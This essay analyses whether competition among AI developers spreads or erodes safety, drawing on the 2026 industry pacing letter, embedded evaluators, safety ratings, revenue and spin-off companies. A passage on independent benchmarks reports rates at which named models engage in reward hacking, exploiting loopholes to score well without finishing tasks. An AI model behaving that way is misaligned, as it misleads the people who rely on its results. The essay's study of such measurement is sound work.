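A company would lose less by slowing down if its rivals slowed down too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling the pace of AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

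The letter did not commit the signatories or their employers to slowing down. It may still have been useful if it changed what companies expect of one another. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, followed in September with a three-step plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets others check what Anthropic does but does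 not slow it down. Agreements between companies to limit their pace would require an exemption from US competition law, which restricts coordination between rivals.

Amodei's rivals welcomed his proposal but made few commitments. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Sam Altman agreed that companies should pace the frontier and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed towards the right path but details remained to be settled. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of a released model, but not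 from an accident inside a laboratory.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord later that month. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations.

| Measure | Who made a commitment | What they committed to | Does it slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nobody | Nothing; employees asked the US government to act | No |
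| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Giving outsiders access like that of employees | Not directly |
| White House accord | Six companies | Independent evaluation | Not directly |
| Anthropic's November measures | Anthropic | Delaying its next model and waiting before using new models to improve later ones | Yes |

Some duties are legally binding. OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with laws including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's rules. Anthropic also addresses California's law in a document separate from its voluntary policy. thezvi sees this as a sign that companies can write one account of their safety practices for regulators and follow another.

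Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if it has strong evidence about them. Independent evaluation could make such conditional promises workable by providing that evidence. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.

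Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Both companies also choose their own reviewers. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks for Anthropic, has less access than METR and needs approval to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially.

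thezvi concluded that the commitment to give evaluators employee-like access had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because companies still had intellectual property to hide. Even so, METR was able to publish its finding about the speed of Anthropic's progress within weeks of the announcement. So Anthropic has kept part of its promise, and competition helps to explain why it hasn't kept all of it: an evaluator who also works with rivals might leak what makes its models better.

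In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, independent tests and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and controls on the overall pace of development. Under his proposal, regulators could block a company from training a model, using it internally, or releasing it. He also recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

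Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, about a sixth to a quarter of that. The difference is some of the clearest evidence that competition limits unilateral restraint, because the same person chose both figures for the same precaution at the same time. It doesn't measure that effect exactly, since Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait, and a company that wants a law may ask for more than it expects to get. Competition reduced Anthropic's restraint but did not eliminate it, since the company accepted some delay that its rivals had not promised to match.

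## An estimate from safety ratings and revenue

If restraint made Anthropic lose ground to less careful rivals, average safety across the industry could fall without any company changing its standards. A rough check is possible because two outside groups rate AI developers on safety or openness, and revenue figures are available for Anthropic and OpenAI. The calculations below are this reference's own. They treat a developer's rating as the safety trait and the factor by which its revenue grew as fitness.

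### The ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts gives each company a letter grade in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute averages the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). A forum post about the first edition, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, reports a C for Anthropic and D+ or lower for the other five companies. The later scores come from the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025*, the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* and the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

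| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

Small changes in these scores mean little. The July 2026 edition kept 35 indicators from the previous one and added two, on companies' responses to serious incidents and on military use. One of the seven reviewers was new. Reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator, and not all of them grade every domain. If five people grade a domain and one of them lowers a company's grade by one step, the company's overall score falls by about 0.01, as much as Anthropic's fell between December and July.

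The index measures what companies disclose as well as what they do. One indicator is whether a company answers the institute's survey. xAI did not answer in 2026, for the first time since the first edition, and its score fell by almost half. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. The scores also do not closely follow company policy. Between the last two editions, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. Its grade for safety frameworks still rose from C+ to B−, although the institute urged it to reverse the change.

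Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower. It uses 100 indicators to score how openly companies describe their models, including the data behind them and their effects. In the first edition (2023), the top scorers among ten companies received between 47 and 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Scores rose in 2024, largely because companies released information while Stanford was assessing them. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, according to Bommasani (2025) in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

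The average then fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney, both new to the index, scored 14 each. Without those two, the average would still have been only about 45. Part of the remaining fall may come from a stricter test, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says the team changed the indicators and set a higher standard for several. Stanford also gathers evidence differently for different companies. In 2025 OpenAI submitted its own report, while Stanford CRFM prepared Anthropic's.

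These changes make the Stanford index unsuitable for the second half of the Price equation, where lower scores caused by a stricter test would appear as a decline in the companies. The 2025 edition also came out before most of the growth that the calculation covers.

### The revenue

Most published revenue figures are annualised, which means they project recent sales over a full year. Anthropic said its annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, in a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026). Reuters reported, citing one source, that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's figure was over $20 billion in 2025, and a press report in August 2026 put it at over $40 billion.

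A report in late September then put OpenAI's annualized revenue near $70 billion. According to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), the actual figure was about $50 billion, and the gap was attributed to partners' gross revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports no growth in the following two months.

Anthropic's stock market filings provide firmer figures. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives revenue of $1.38 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) quotes an unnamed person who put OpenAI's revenue for that quarter at $10 billion, nearly three times the figure a year earlier.

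| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised, end of 2025 | $9 billion | $20 billion |
| Annualised, summer 2026 | $65 billion | $40 billion |
| Annualised, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | $50 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.38 billion | about $3.3 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |

The $81 billion is also Anthropic's own figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic annualises 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions, and that nobody outside the company has verified the data.

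### The calculation

The main version uses the index scores from December 2025 and July 2026, and revenue from the end of 2025 and the summer of 2026.

1. At the start, Anthropic had 9/29 of the two companies' revenue, or 0.310, and OpenAI had 0.690. Their average score, weighted by revenue, was 0.310 × 2.67 + 0.690 × 2.31 = 2.422.
2. At the end, Anthropic had 65/105, or 0.619, and OpenAI had 0.381. The average was 0.619 × 2.66 + 0.381 × 2.28 = 2.515.
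3. The part due to differences in growth is the change in Anthropic's share multiplied by the initial gap in scores: (0.619 − 0.310) × (2.67 − 2.31) = +0.111.
4. The part due to changes in each company's own score is 0.619 × (−0.01) + 0.381 × (−0.03) = −0.018.

The average therefore rose by about 0.09, less than a third of the step from C to C+. Between-developer selection accounts for more than the whole rise. The part due to changed scores can't be divided further, because the ratings are for companies, not models. That part combines shifts in use among a company's models, changes in its policies and changes in how the panel graded it.

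The same four steps with other figures give these results:

| Revenue figures | Index editions | Anthropic's share | Due to growth | Due to changed scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 to summer 2026 | December 2025, July 2026 | 31% to 62% | +0.11 | −0.02 | +0.09 |
| The same, with OpenAI at $70 billion | December 2025, July 2026 | 31% to 48% | +0.06 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| End of 2025 to end of October 2026 | December 2025, July 2026 | 31% to 62% | +0.11 | −0.02 | +0.09 |
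| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | July 2025, July 2026 | 29% to 63% | +0.18 | +0.08 | +0.26 |

The growth part is positive in every row because the company with the higher rating grew faster. Its sign would have reversed only if OpenAI's revenue had reached about $144 billion by the summer, far above any reported figure. The part due to changed scores is much less stable. It turns positive over the longer period because OpenAI's score rose by 0.21 between July and December 2025.

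A consistent difference in accounting between companies changes the estimate only slightly. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warns that Anthropic counts revenue gross, which makes its figures look larger than those of companies that report net. If OpenAI's figures had to be 40% higher at both dates to match, the growth part would be 0.106 instead of 0.111. A change of method between the dates distorts the estimate more, and the $70 billion figure may contain one, since it appears to compare a gross figure with an earlier net one.

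Leaving out the other developers is a bigger problem. Google and Meta combine AI sales with much larger businesses, so they have no comparable revenue figure. Under the adjustment for newcomers, the rise of 0.09 would disappear if companies with xAI's July score of 0.65 had gone from no revenue to 5% of the total.

### Other measures of safety

A different safety measure can remove or reverse the result. In risk assessment, the domain closest to the example of completing tests before release, Anthropic and OpenAI both had a B in December 2025 and a C+ in July 2026. Because they started with the same grade, faster growth by either company does not affect the average, and its entire fall from 3.0 to 2.3 comes from their lower grades. Letter grades are too coarse to show small differences, so growth may still have had a small effect.

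OpenAI can even do better than Anthropic in tests of individual models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks run by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. One covers reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%.

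There are no earlier results to compare, but Okasha's version of the Price equation calculates selection from the final scores. If these rates applied to all of each company's sales, Anthropic's rise from 31% to 62% of revenue would have raised the average rate of reward hacking by 0.31 × 3.3, or about one percentage point. Selection between developers in 2026 therefore favoured safety as the Future of Life Institute's panel grades it, but worked against safety as this benchmark measures it.

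### Why customers chose Anthropic

With only two companies, any trait on which Anthropic, the faster-growing one, scores higher will covary positively with growth, whether or not it caused that growth. For example, Anthropic's name has nine letters and OpenAI's has six, so by the same calculation growth lengthened the average developer's name by 0.9 letters, but this isn't evidence that customers prefer long names.

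Coding is a more plausible cause of Anthropic's lead in sales than safety. The Wall Street Journal, cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), attributes the lead partly to the company's popular coding tool. That tool, Claude Code, came out in 2025. By October of that year it was bringing in almost $1 billion of Anthropic's nearly $7 billion in annualised revenue, according to Inc. Russia (2025), and business customers provided about 80% of the total.

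A few buyers can also have a large effect. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Much of the later growth came from existing customers. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. They may have stayed partly because they trusted the company, but it's hard to see how a nearly constant safety rating could explain a ninefold increase in spending.

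Short-term changes in spending are also hard to reconcile with a preference for safety. Freedom Bunker describes a Wall Street Journal chart based on data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. OpenAI's share of business spending, compared with Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January 2026 to nearly 60% after GPT-6 came out in September, then fell back to the mid-30s. Using the index scores, the growth part is about −0.14 for the rise and about +0.10 for the fall. Selection on safety would have changed direction within months while the ratings hardly moved. OpenRouter's users can switch models easily, so they may respond to new releases faster than most businesses do.

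There is little direct evidence that buyers pay for safety. inter.capital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, a text aimed at investors, claims that Anthropic's governance and safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare, where buyers screen suppliers for governance. It offers no procurement records for this claim, and it lists coding first among Claude's advantages, citing a 42% to 54% share of business coding work, compared with about 21% for OpenAI.

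The claim about defence also conflicts with Anthropic's best-known dispute with a customer, in which the buyer punished the company for restraint. *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion* (Small, 2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it pressed for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The decision cut off its sales to the government and some other firms. But Anthropic's annualised revenue was over $19 billion at the time and had passed $30 billion by April, so the lost sales did not stop its growth.

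Buyers probably value some kinds of safety more than others. A business that gives an agent access to its email has a strong reason to pay for resistance to prompt injection (instructions that attackers hide in material the model reads), because the business would be the victim. It has much less reason to pay for precautions against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. The AI Safety Index averages measures of both kinds of safety, so even a proven link between its scores and sales would not show which kind customers had rewarded.

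### Data for a better estimate

A proper version of the calculation would need:

- **Safety scores for each model.** The same outside group would have to run the same tests at the start and end of the period, as Gray Swan could if it keeps its benchmarks unchanged.
- **Use or revenue for each model.** Companies would have to count it in the same way at both dates.
- **A record of succession.** It would show which model replaced which, and where customers of a withdrawn model went.
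- **Many more developers.** Google, Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies and the developers of openly released models would all have to be included, with use as the measure of fitness where a model is free.

To find out whether safety attracts customers, researchers could ask business buyers to choose between offers that vary independently in price, coding ability and safety record. They could also compare sales before and after new safety ratings appear, using companies whose ratings moved in different directions and that released no new model in the same weeks.

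## AI companies founded after disagreements over safety

A careful company can spread its standards by growing or through new companies that its staff leave to start. MLS2 measures success in the second way. Safety would spread through new companies if they resembled the companies or people they came from, and if careful companies produced more of them than careless ones. Anthropic is the obvious case to examine because its founders came from OpenAI.

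### Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research and had led its work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy, and Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper.

Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group had believed models would keep improving with more computing power, but that scale was not enough without work on alignment or safety. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that the group had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because it opposed selling AI. He said the dispute was over how to do these things, and that it was more productive to pursue one's own vision than to argue with someone else's. Safety was therefore part of a wider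 disagreement about how to run an AI company.

The origins of Safe Superintelligence are harder to interpret. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, then said he regretted it. He left in May 2024 and announced the new company a month later with Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and the investor Daniel Gross. They promised to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, and to protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. They also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them.

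Sutskever left without protesting publicly, and said in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. In 2025, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about a memo he had written to board members before the vote. In the memo, he accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, which are complaints more about management than about safety. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with Sutskever and resigned the same week, publicly wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic instead of founding a company.

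Money is also hard to rule out as a motive. Investors reportedly valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in April 2025, before it had released anything, so its founders could act on their principles and still gain financially.

### Companies founded for other reasons

These two cases could suggest that people usually leave AI laboratories over safety. The table lists some prominent companies that former laboratory staff launched in 2025 and early 2026.

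| Company | Where founders had worked | Main stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | AI that people can understand and customise |
| Periodic Labs | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | AI that does experiments in physical science |
| Ricursive Intelligence | Google DeepMind | AI that designs computer chips |
| AMI Labs | Meta | Models of the physical world, as an alternative to language models |
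| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | AI that learns from its own experience |
| Humans& | Anthropic, xAI, Google | AI that helps people work together |

None of them gave safety as its main purpose, although Thinking Machines promised to share safety methods along with some of its research and code. Other founders wanted more openness, including the two former Google DeepMind researchers who started Reflection AI in 2024. It raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build openly available models. Still others wanted to move faster. In 2025, former researchers from the institute Epoch AI founded Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy.

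This count is incomplete, and founders' announcements are partly advertising. But a researcher who studied only Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence would greatly overestimate how often new AI companies begin with a concern for safety.

### Why employees found rivals

Disagreement has produced new companies in many industries. Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, examined the histories of leading spin-offs in cars, semiconductors and lasers. Eight of the nine car companies began with a dispute at the parent firm. Roy Chapin and Howard Coffin, for example, left Olds Motor Works in 1906 after its owners withdrew support for their four-cylinder car. Fairchild Semiconductor began when eight employees left the physicist William Shockley's company, and Fairchild's own staff later founded 24 other companies, including Intel.

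Klepper and Thompson model such disputes as differences of opinion about the best strategy. If the best strategy is θ and the company chooses x, the company is worth

v = A − (θ − x)²

where A is its value under the best strategy. Nobody knows θ, so each manager estimates it from incomplete information, and the company adopts a weighted average of the managers' estimates. A manager whose estimate differs from the company's choice by Δ expects the company to lose Δ² in value by ignoring the advice. The manager leaves once Δ² reaches k, the cost of starting a new company.

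Suppose a safety score between 0 and 1 represents strategy. If k is 0.09, a manager leaves when the gap reaches 0.3. If eager investors reduce k to 0.01, the manager leaves at a gap of 0.1. Cheap capital should therefore produce more spin-offs over smaller disagreements, which fits the number of new AI laboratories since 2024.

The model also predicts more departures when managers lose influence. In several industries, spin-offs were more common around the time another company acquired the parent. In semiconductors, they were also more common at firms that had hired a chief executive from outside. Sutskever likewise left OpenAI after a fight for control of the company.

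In Klepper and Thompson's model, managers all want to maximise the company's value and disagree only about how. People who disagree about safety may also disagree about how much harm to outsiders should count, and no evidence about the company's value would settle that. The case histories are also limited because they cover mostly successful spin-offs and rely partly on accounts from founders, who have reason to describe a quarrel as a matter of principle.

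In the industries that Klepper and Thompson reviewed, better-performing companies generally produced more spin-offs. Performance here means things like market share, technology and survival, so the finding doesn't imply that careful companies produce more spin-offs. A company that listens to its safety-minded staff may produce fewer, because those staff have less reason to leave.

### Offspring that differ from their parents

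Founders who leave a company over safety want their new company to differ from the old one, which also complicates inheritance. Suppose developer E scores 0.4 for safety and developer F scores 0.8. Two groups of dissenters leave E and each start a company that scores 0.7, while nobody leaves F. The average score, counting each company equally, rises from 0.6 to 0.65.

If fitness in the Price equation is the number of companies descended from each original one, including itself, selection between developers lowers average safety by 0.10, because E, the careless company, left three descendants and the careful one left only one. Transmission change raises average safety by 0.15, because E's descendants average 0.6 while E scored 0.4. Average safety therefore rises by 0.05, even though selection favoured the careless company.

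Heritability measures how much of the difference between parents reappears in their offspring. If impatient staff also left F and founded a company that scored 0.5, the more careful parent, which scored 0.4 higher, would have offspring that scored 0.2 lower, a slope of −0.5. Helping careful companies to reproduce would then make the next generation less careful.

Treating the founders as the parents avoids this odd result. E's two offshoots closely resemble the groups that started them, so heritability is then high. But the unit that reproduces is now a faction inside a company, and selection on whole companies may do little to help that faction.

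Thompson and Chen (2011) also point out, in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, that many spin-offs continue old ideas that their parents are abandoning. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to benefit humanity without needing to make a profit. Someone who thinks it drifted from that promise could see Anthropic or Safe Superintelligence as closer to the original laboratory than OpenAI is now.

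Evidence from law firms suggests that new firms can inherit social practices from the firms where their founders used to work. Phillips (2005), in *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, studied 134 Silicon Valley law firms whose founders had worked at other firms in the area. Founders were more likely to promote women to partner if their old firms had long had women partners, and less likely if women there had long held only junior positions.

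If the parent firm had women partners for an extra 10% of its history, its offspring promoted women at an estimated rate about 2.4 times as high, other things being equal. If the parent had women in junior positions for an extra 10% of its history, the rate roughly halved. These estimates are uncertain because such promotions occurred in fewer than 20 of the 788 firm-years in the data, and the model includes about 30 other variables. The inheritance was stronger when the offspring organised its work like the parent.

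Some of the resemblance between law firms and the firms their former lawyers founded came from the lawyers' earlier choice of employer. Lawyers who had joined firms with women partners were more likely to promote women in their own firms, but Phillips still found an effect of the parent firm's history after allowing for this. In AI, someone who joined OpenAI because of its stated mission might have founded a careful company regardless of what they learned there.

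The July 2026 scores from the AI Safety Index allow a small comparison between AI companies and their parents:

| Company | Score | Parents include | Parents' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | OpenAI | 2.28 |
| xAI | 0.65 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 2.28, 2.01 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Google DeepMind, Meta | 2.01, 1.32 |

Only Anthropic scores higher on the index than the companies its founders came from. Mistral's founders emphasised open models, whereas Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, gave safety as a reason for starting xAI. He argued in 2023 that an AI that sought the truth would be unlikely to destroy humanity. Three companies are too few to estimate heritability, and the index partly measures disclosure, but the comparison shows that neither a careful parent company nor a founder's stated concern for safety ensures that a new company will be careful.

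### A model of groups that split

Biologists have worked out when cooperation spreads among groups that reproduce by splitting. *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) models a population divided into m groups with at most n members each. A cooperator lowers its own payoff by c to raise that of another member of its group by b, and a defector gives nothing. Individuals with higher payoffs reproduce faster, and their offspring join the same group. When a group outgrows its maximum size, it usually loses a random member. Occasionally it splits in two instead, with its members divided at random, and another group disappears to keep the number of groups constant.

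Groups with many cooperators grow faster and therefore split more often. If splits are rare, each group usually becomes all cooperators or all defectors before it splits. One can then calculate a single cooperator's chance of taking over the whole population in two steps, where w is a small number that measures the strength of selection:

chance of taking over its group = (1/n)[1 − w((n − 1)c + b)/2]

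chance of that group's descendants replacing all others = (1/m)[1 + w(m − 1)(b − c)/2]

A trait with no effect on payoffs would take over with probability 1/nm. For small w, the product of the two chances exceeds this when (m − 1)(b − c) is greater than (n − 1)c + b, which simplifies to

b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2)

With many groups, this is almost the same as the condition for which the model is known, b/c > 1 + n/m.

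The benefit must be more than 2.25 times the cost in a population of ten groups with ten members each, and more than 126 times the cost in an industry of ten companies with 1,000 employees each. In the industry example, the individuals would be employees, and they would reproduce by hiring people who share their attitudes. A cooperator might spend time on safety when spending it on a product would have earned a promotion. This kind of selection works poorly with a few large companies, because defectors have many opportunities to spread within each company and each company has few others to replace.

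Migration makes the condition harder to meet. If each group sends out an average of z migrants between splits, and z is small compared with n, the condition becomes approximately

b/c > 1 + z + n/m

With 20 groups of 100, five migrants per split raise the threshold from 6 to 11. Migrants carry defection into cooperative groups, where it spreads, and cooperators who move to groups of defectors usually disappear.

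Anthropic's founders chose one another, whereas the model in *Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities* divides a group's members at random when it splits. This difference helps safety because founders who leave over safety don't depend on luck to end up with safety-minded colleagues. Small new groups in the model can consist entirely of cooperators by chance. But if a fifth of a company's employees are safety-minded, three founders picked at random would all be safety-minded only 0.8% of the time, and ten founders about once in ten million times.

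The other difference is which company the new one displaces. According to *The cancellation effect at the group level*, existing models of group selection assume that every group competes equally with every other. A new AI company may compete most with its parent, because it sells similar products to similar customers. If new groups resembled their parents, this would weaken selection for cooperation, since cooperative groups would often displace their own relatives. When founders leave in protest over safety, it could strengthen safety, because the company losing customers would be the one they considered careless.

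But the model also depends on cooperative groups splitting more often because cooperation makes them grow. AI companies have split over disputes, and investors have financed new ones before they had customers, so there is no comparable reason for careful companies to split more often.

### Staff who move between laboratories

AI researchers often change employers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment. He left after about six months and joined Thinking Machines. Two other founders of Thinking Machines, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

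Random movement of this kind should make companies more alike. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* presents a model in which more migration and larger groups lower cooperation, while more frequent conflict between groups raises it. But in the model from *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow*, altruism can spread even when many individuals move at random.

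Movement between groups can even help cooperation if people sort themselves. *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* describes simulated organisms that form and leave groups according to simple rules about how closely to follow their neighbours. Cooperators end up together, although no organism can recognise them and they do not seek each other out.

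AI researchers can recognise each other's views and choose employers accordingly. Leike and Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and gave safety or alignment as a reason. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. However, SignalFire counted engineers in general, who may have moved for better pay, interesting work or a more promising employer. To find out whether these moves sort people by their concern for safety, researchers would need to know what they had worked on or believed before moving.

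When safety-minded employees leave a company for a rival, the share of such employees at the first company falls. If 200 of its 1,000 employees are safety-minded and 100 of them move, that share drops from 20% to 11%. The industry still has the same number of safety-minded staff, because the rival gains only the people the first company loses.

### Losses at the parent and a new competitor

Departures can also damage the original company commercially. In *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, Phillips (2002) followed 513 Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996, 137 of which had founders from other local firms. When members left to start a new firm, the old firm's annual risk of failure rose about fourfold, and it was still about 2.5 times the usual level after five years. The risk was about seven times the usual level if the new firm shared more than half of the old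 one's practice areas, but only about 1.5 times if it shared a quarter or less.

Phillips tested whether lawyers were leaving because their firms were already failing. Firms with a higher predicted risk of failure were not significantly more likely to have lawyers leave to start new firms, so this probably doesn't explain the result. In their first six years, the new firms had a risk of failure about 38% lower than that of other start-ups. Founders seem to have taken useful clients, contacts and working methods with them.

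OpenAI did not fail after Anthropic's founders left, and it released ChatGPT less than two years later. Phillips warns that the harm to parent firms may occur only in small and medium-sized organisations, since no firm in the data had more than 500 lawyers. The advantage to offspring firms fits Anthropic better. Its founders knew how to build large language models and how to study their safety, so the company inherited OpenAI's ability to compete along with its founders' caution.

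The loss of influence inside OpenAI is harder to measure. Suppose that dissenters have a fifth of the influence at a company and want a safety score of 0.9, while everyone else wants 0.4. If the company takes a weighted average, as in Klepper and Thompson's model, it scores 0.5. After the dissenters leave, it scores 0.4 and their new company scores 0.9. The average score, weighted by use, rises only if the new company wins more than a fifth of the two companies' combined use. The break-even share always equals the share of influence the dissenters gave up.

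Anthropic had about 62% of the two companies' combined revenue by the summer of 2026, so it has probably passed this threshold. But the calculation assumes that each company keeps its standards after the split. Anthropic has since loosened some of its promises and cited competition as a reason, and OpenAI may have taken fewer precautions than it would have without such a strong rival.

OpenAI rebuilt some of its safety work after the group that founded Anthropic left. In July 2023, it set up the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Leike and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. When both men left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that August that about half of the staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left. Many did not join spin-offs, so departures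 to new companies explain only part of this loss.

A careful spin-off can also influence companies that none of its founders worked for. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. This order is consistent with imitation, but Anthropic's example was not the only influence. METR had promoted such policies to several companies, and the British government had asked developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023.

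Anthropic's effect on the race is also mixed. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It opened Claude to customers only in March 2023, after ChatGPT had set off a commercial race. A year later it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed GPT-4 on most common benchmarks. By then, the company was another strong competitor that would not have existed if its founders had stayed at OpenAI. In Han and colleagues' model of a short race, selection is less likely to favour safety when there are more developers.

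OpenAI's founders had also hoped that a new laboratory would make AI safer. They wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, and they recruited Sutskever from Google. The rival they created also sped up the race.

Whether Anthropic's founders could have achieved more by staying at OpenAI depends on how much power they would have had there. In November 2023, four members of OpenAI's six-person board removed Altman, but he returned within five days after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The board members had said they removed him because he was not consistently candid with them, not because of safety. But if a majority of the board could not enforce its decision, a group of researchers would probably have struggled to impose a slower pace.

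## When a company's success harms its country or the world

A developer's growth can also harm its country or the world. The harms disputed in 2026 included the loss of young workers' jobs, the loss of a country's military lead, and weaker security at organisations that had never dealt with the developer.

### Automation that costs firms their customers

When a firm replaces employees with AI, it keeps all the savings on wages. The former employees then have less to spend, but most of the sales that disappear belong to other firms. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this with an industry of N identical firms and three other quantities:

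- s is what a firm saves when AI does a task instead of an employee.
- ℓ is the spending the industry loses for each automated task. It equals λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, η is the fraction of lost pay that displaced workers recover through new jobs or benefits, and λ is the fraction of their income that workers spend on the industry's products.
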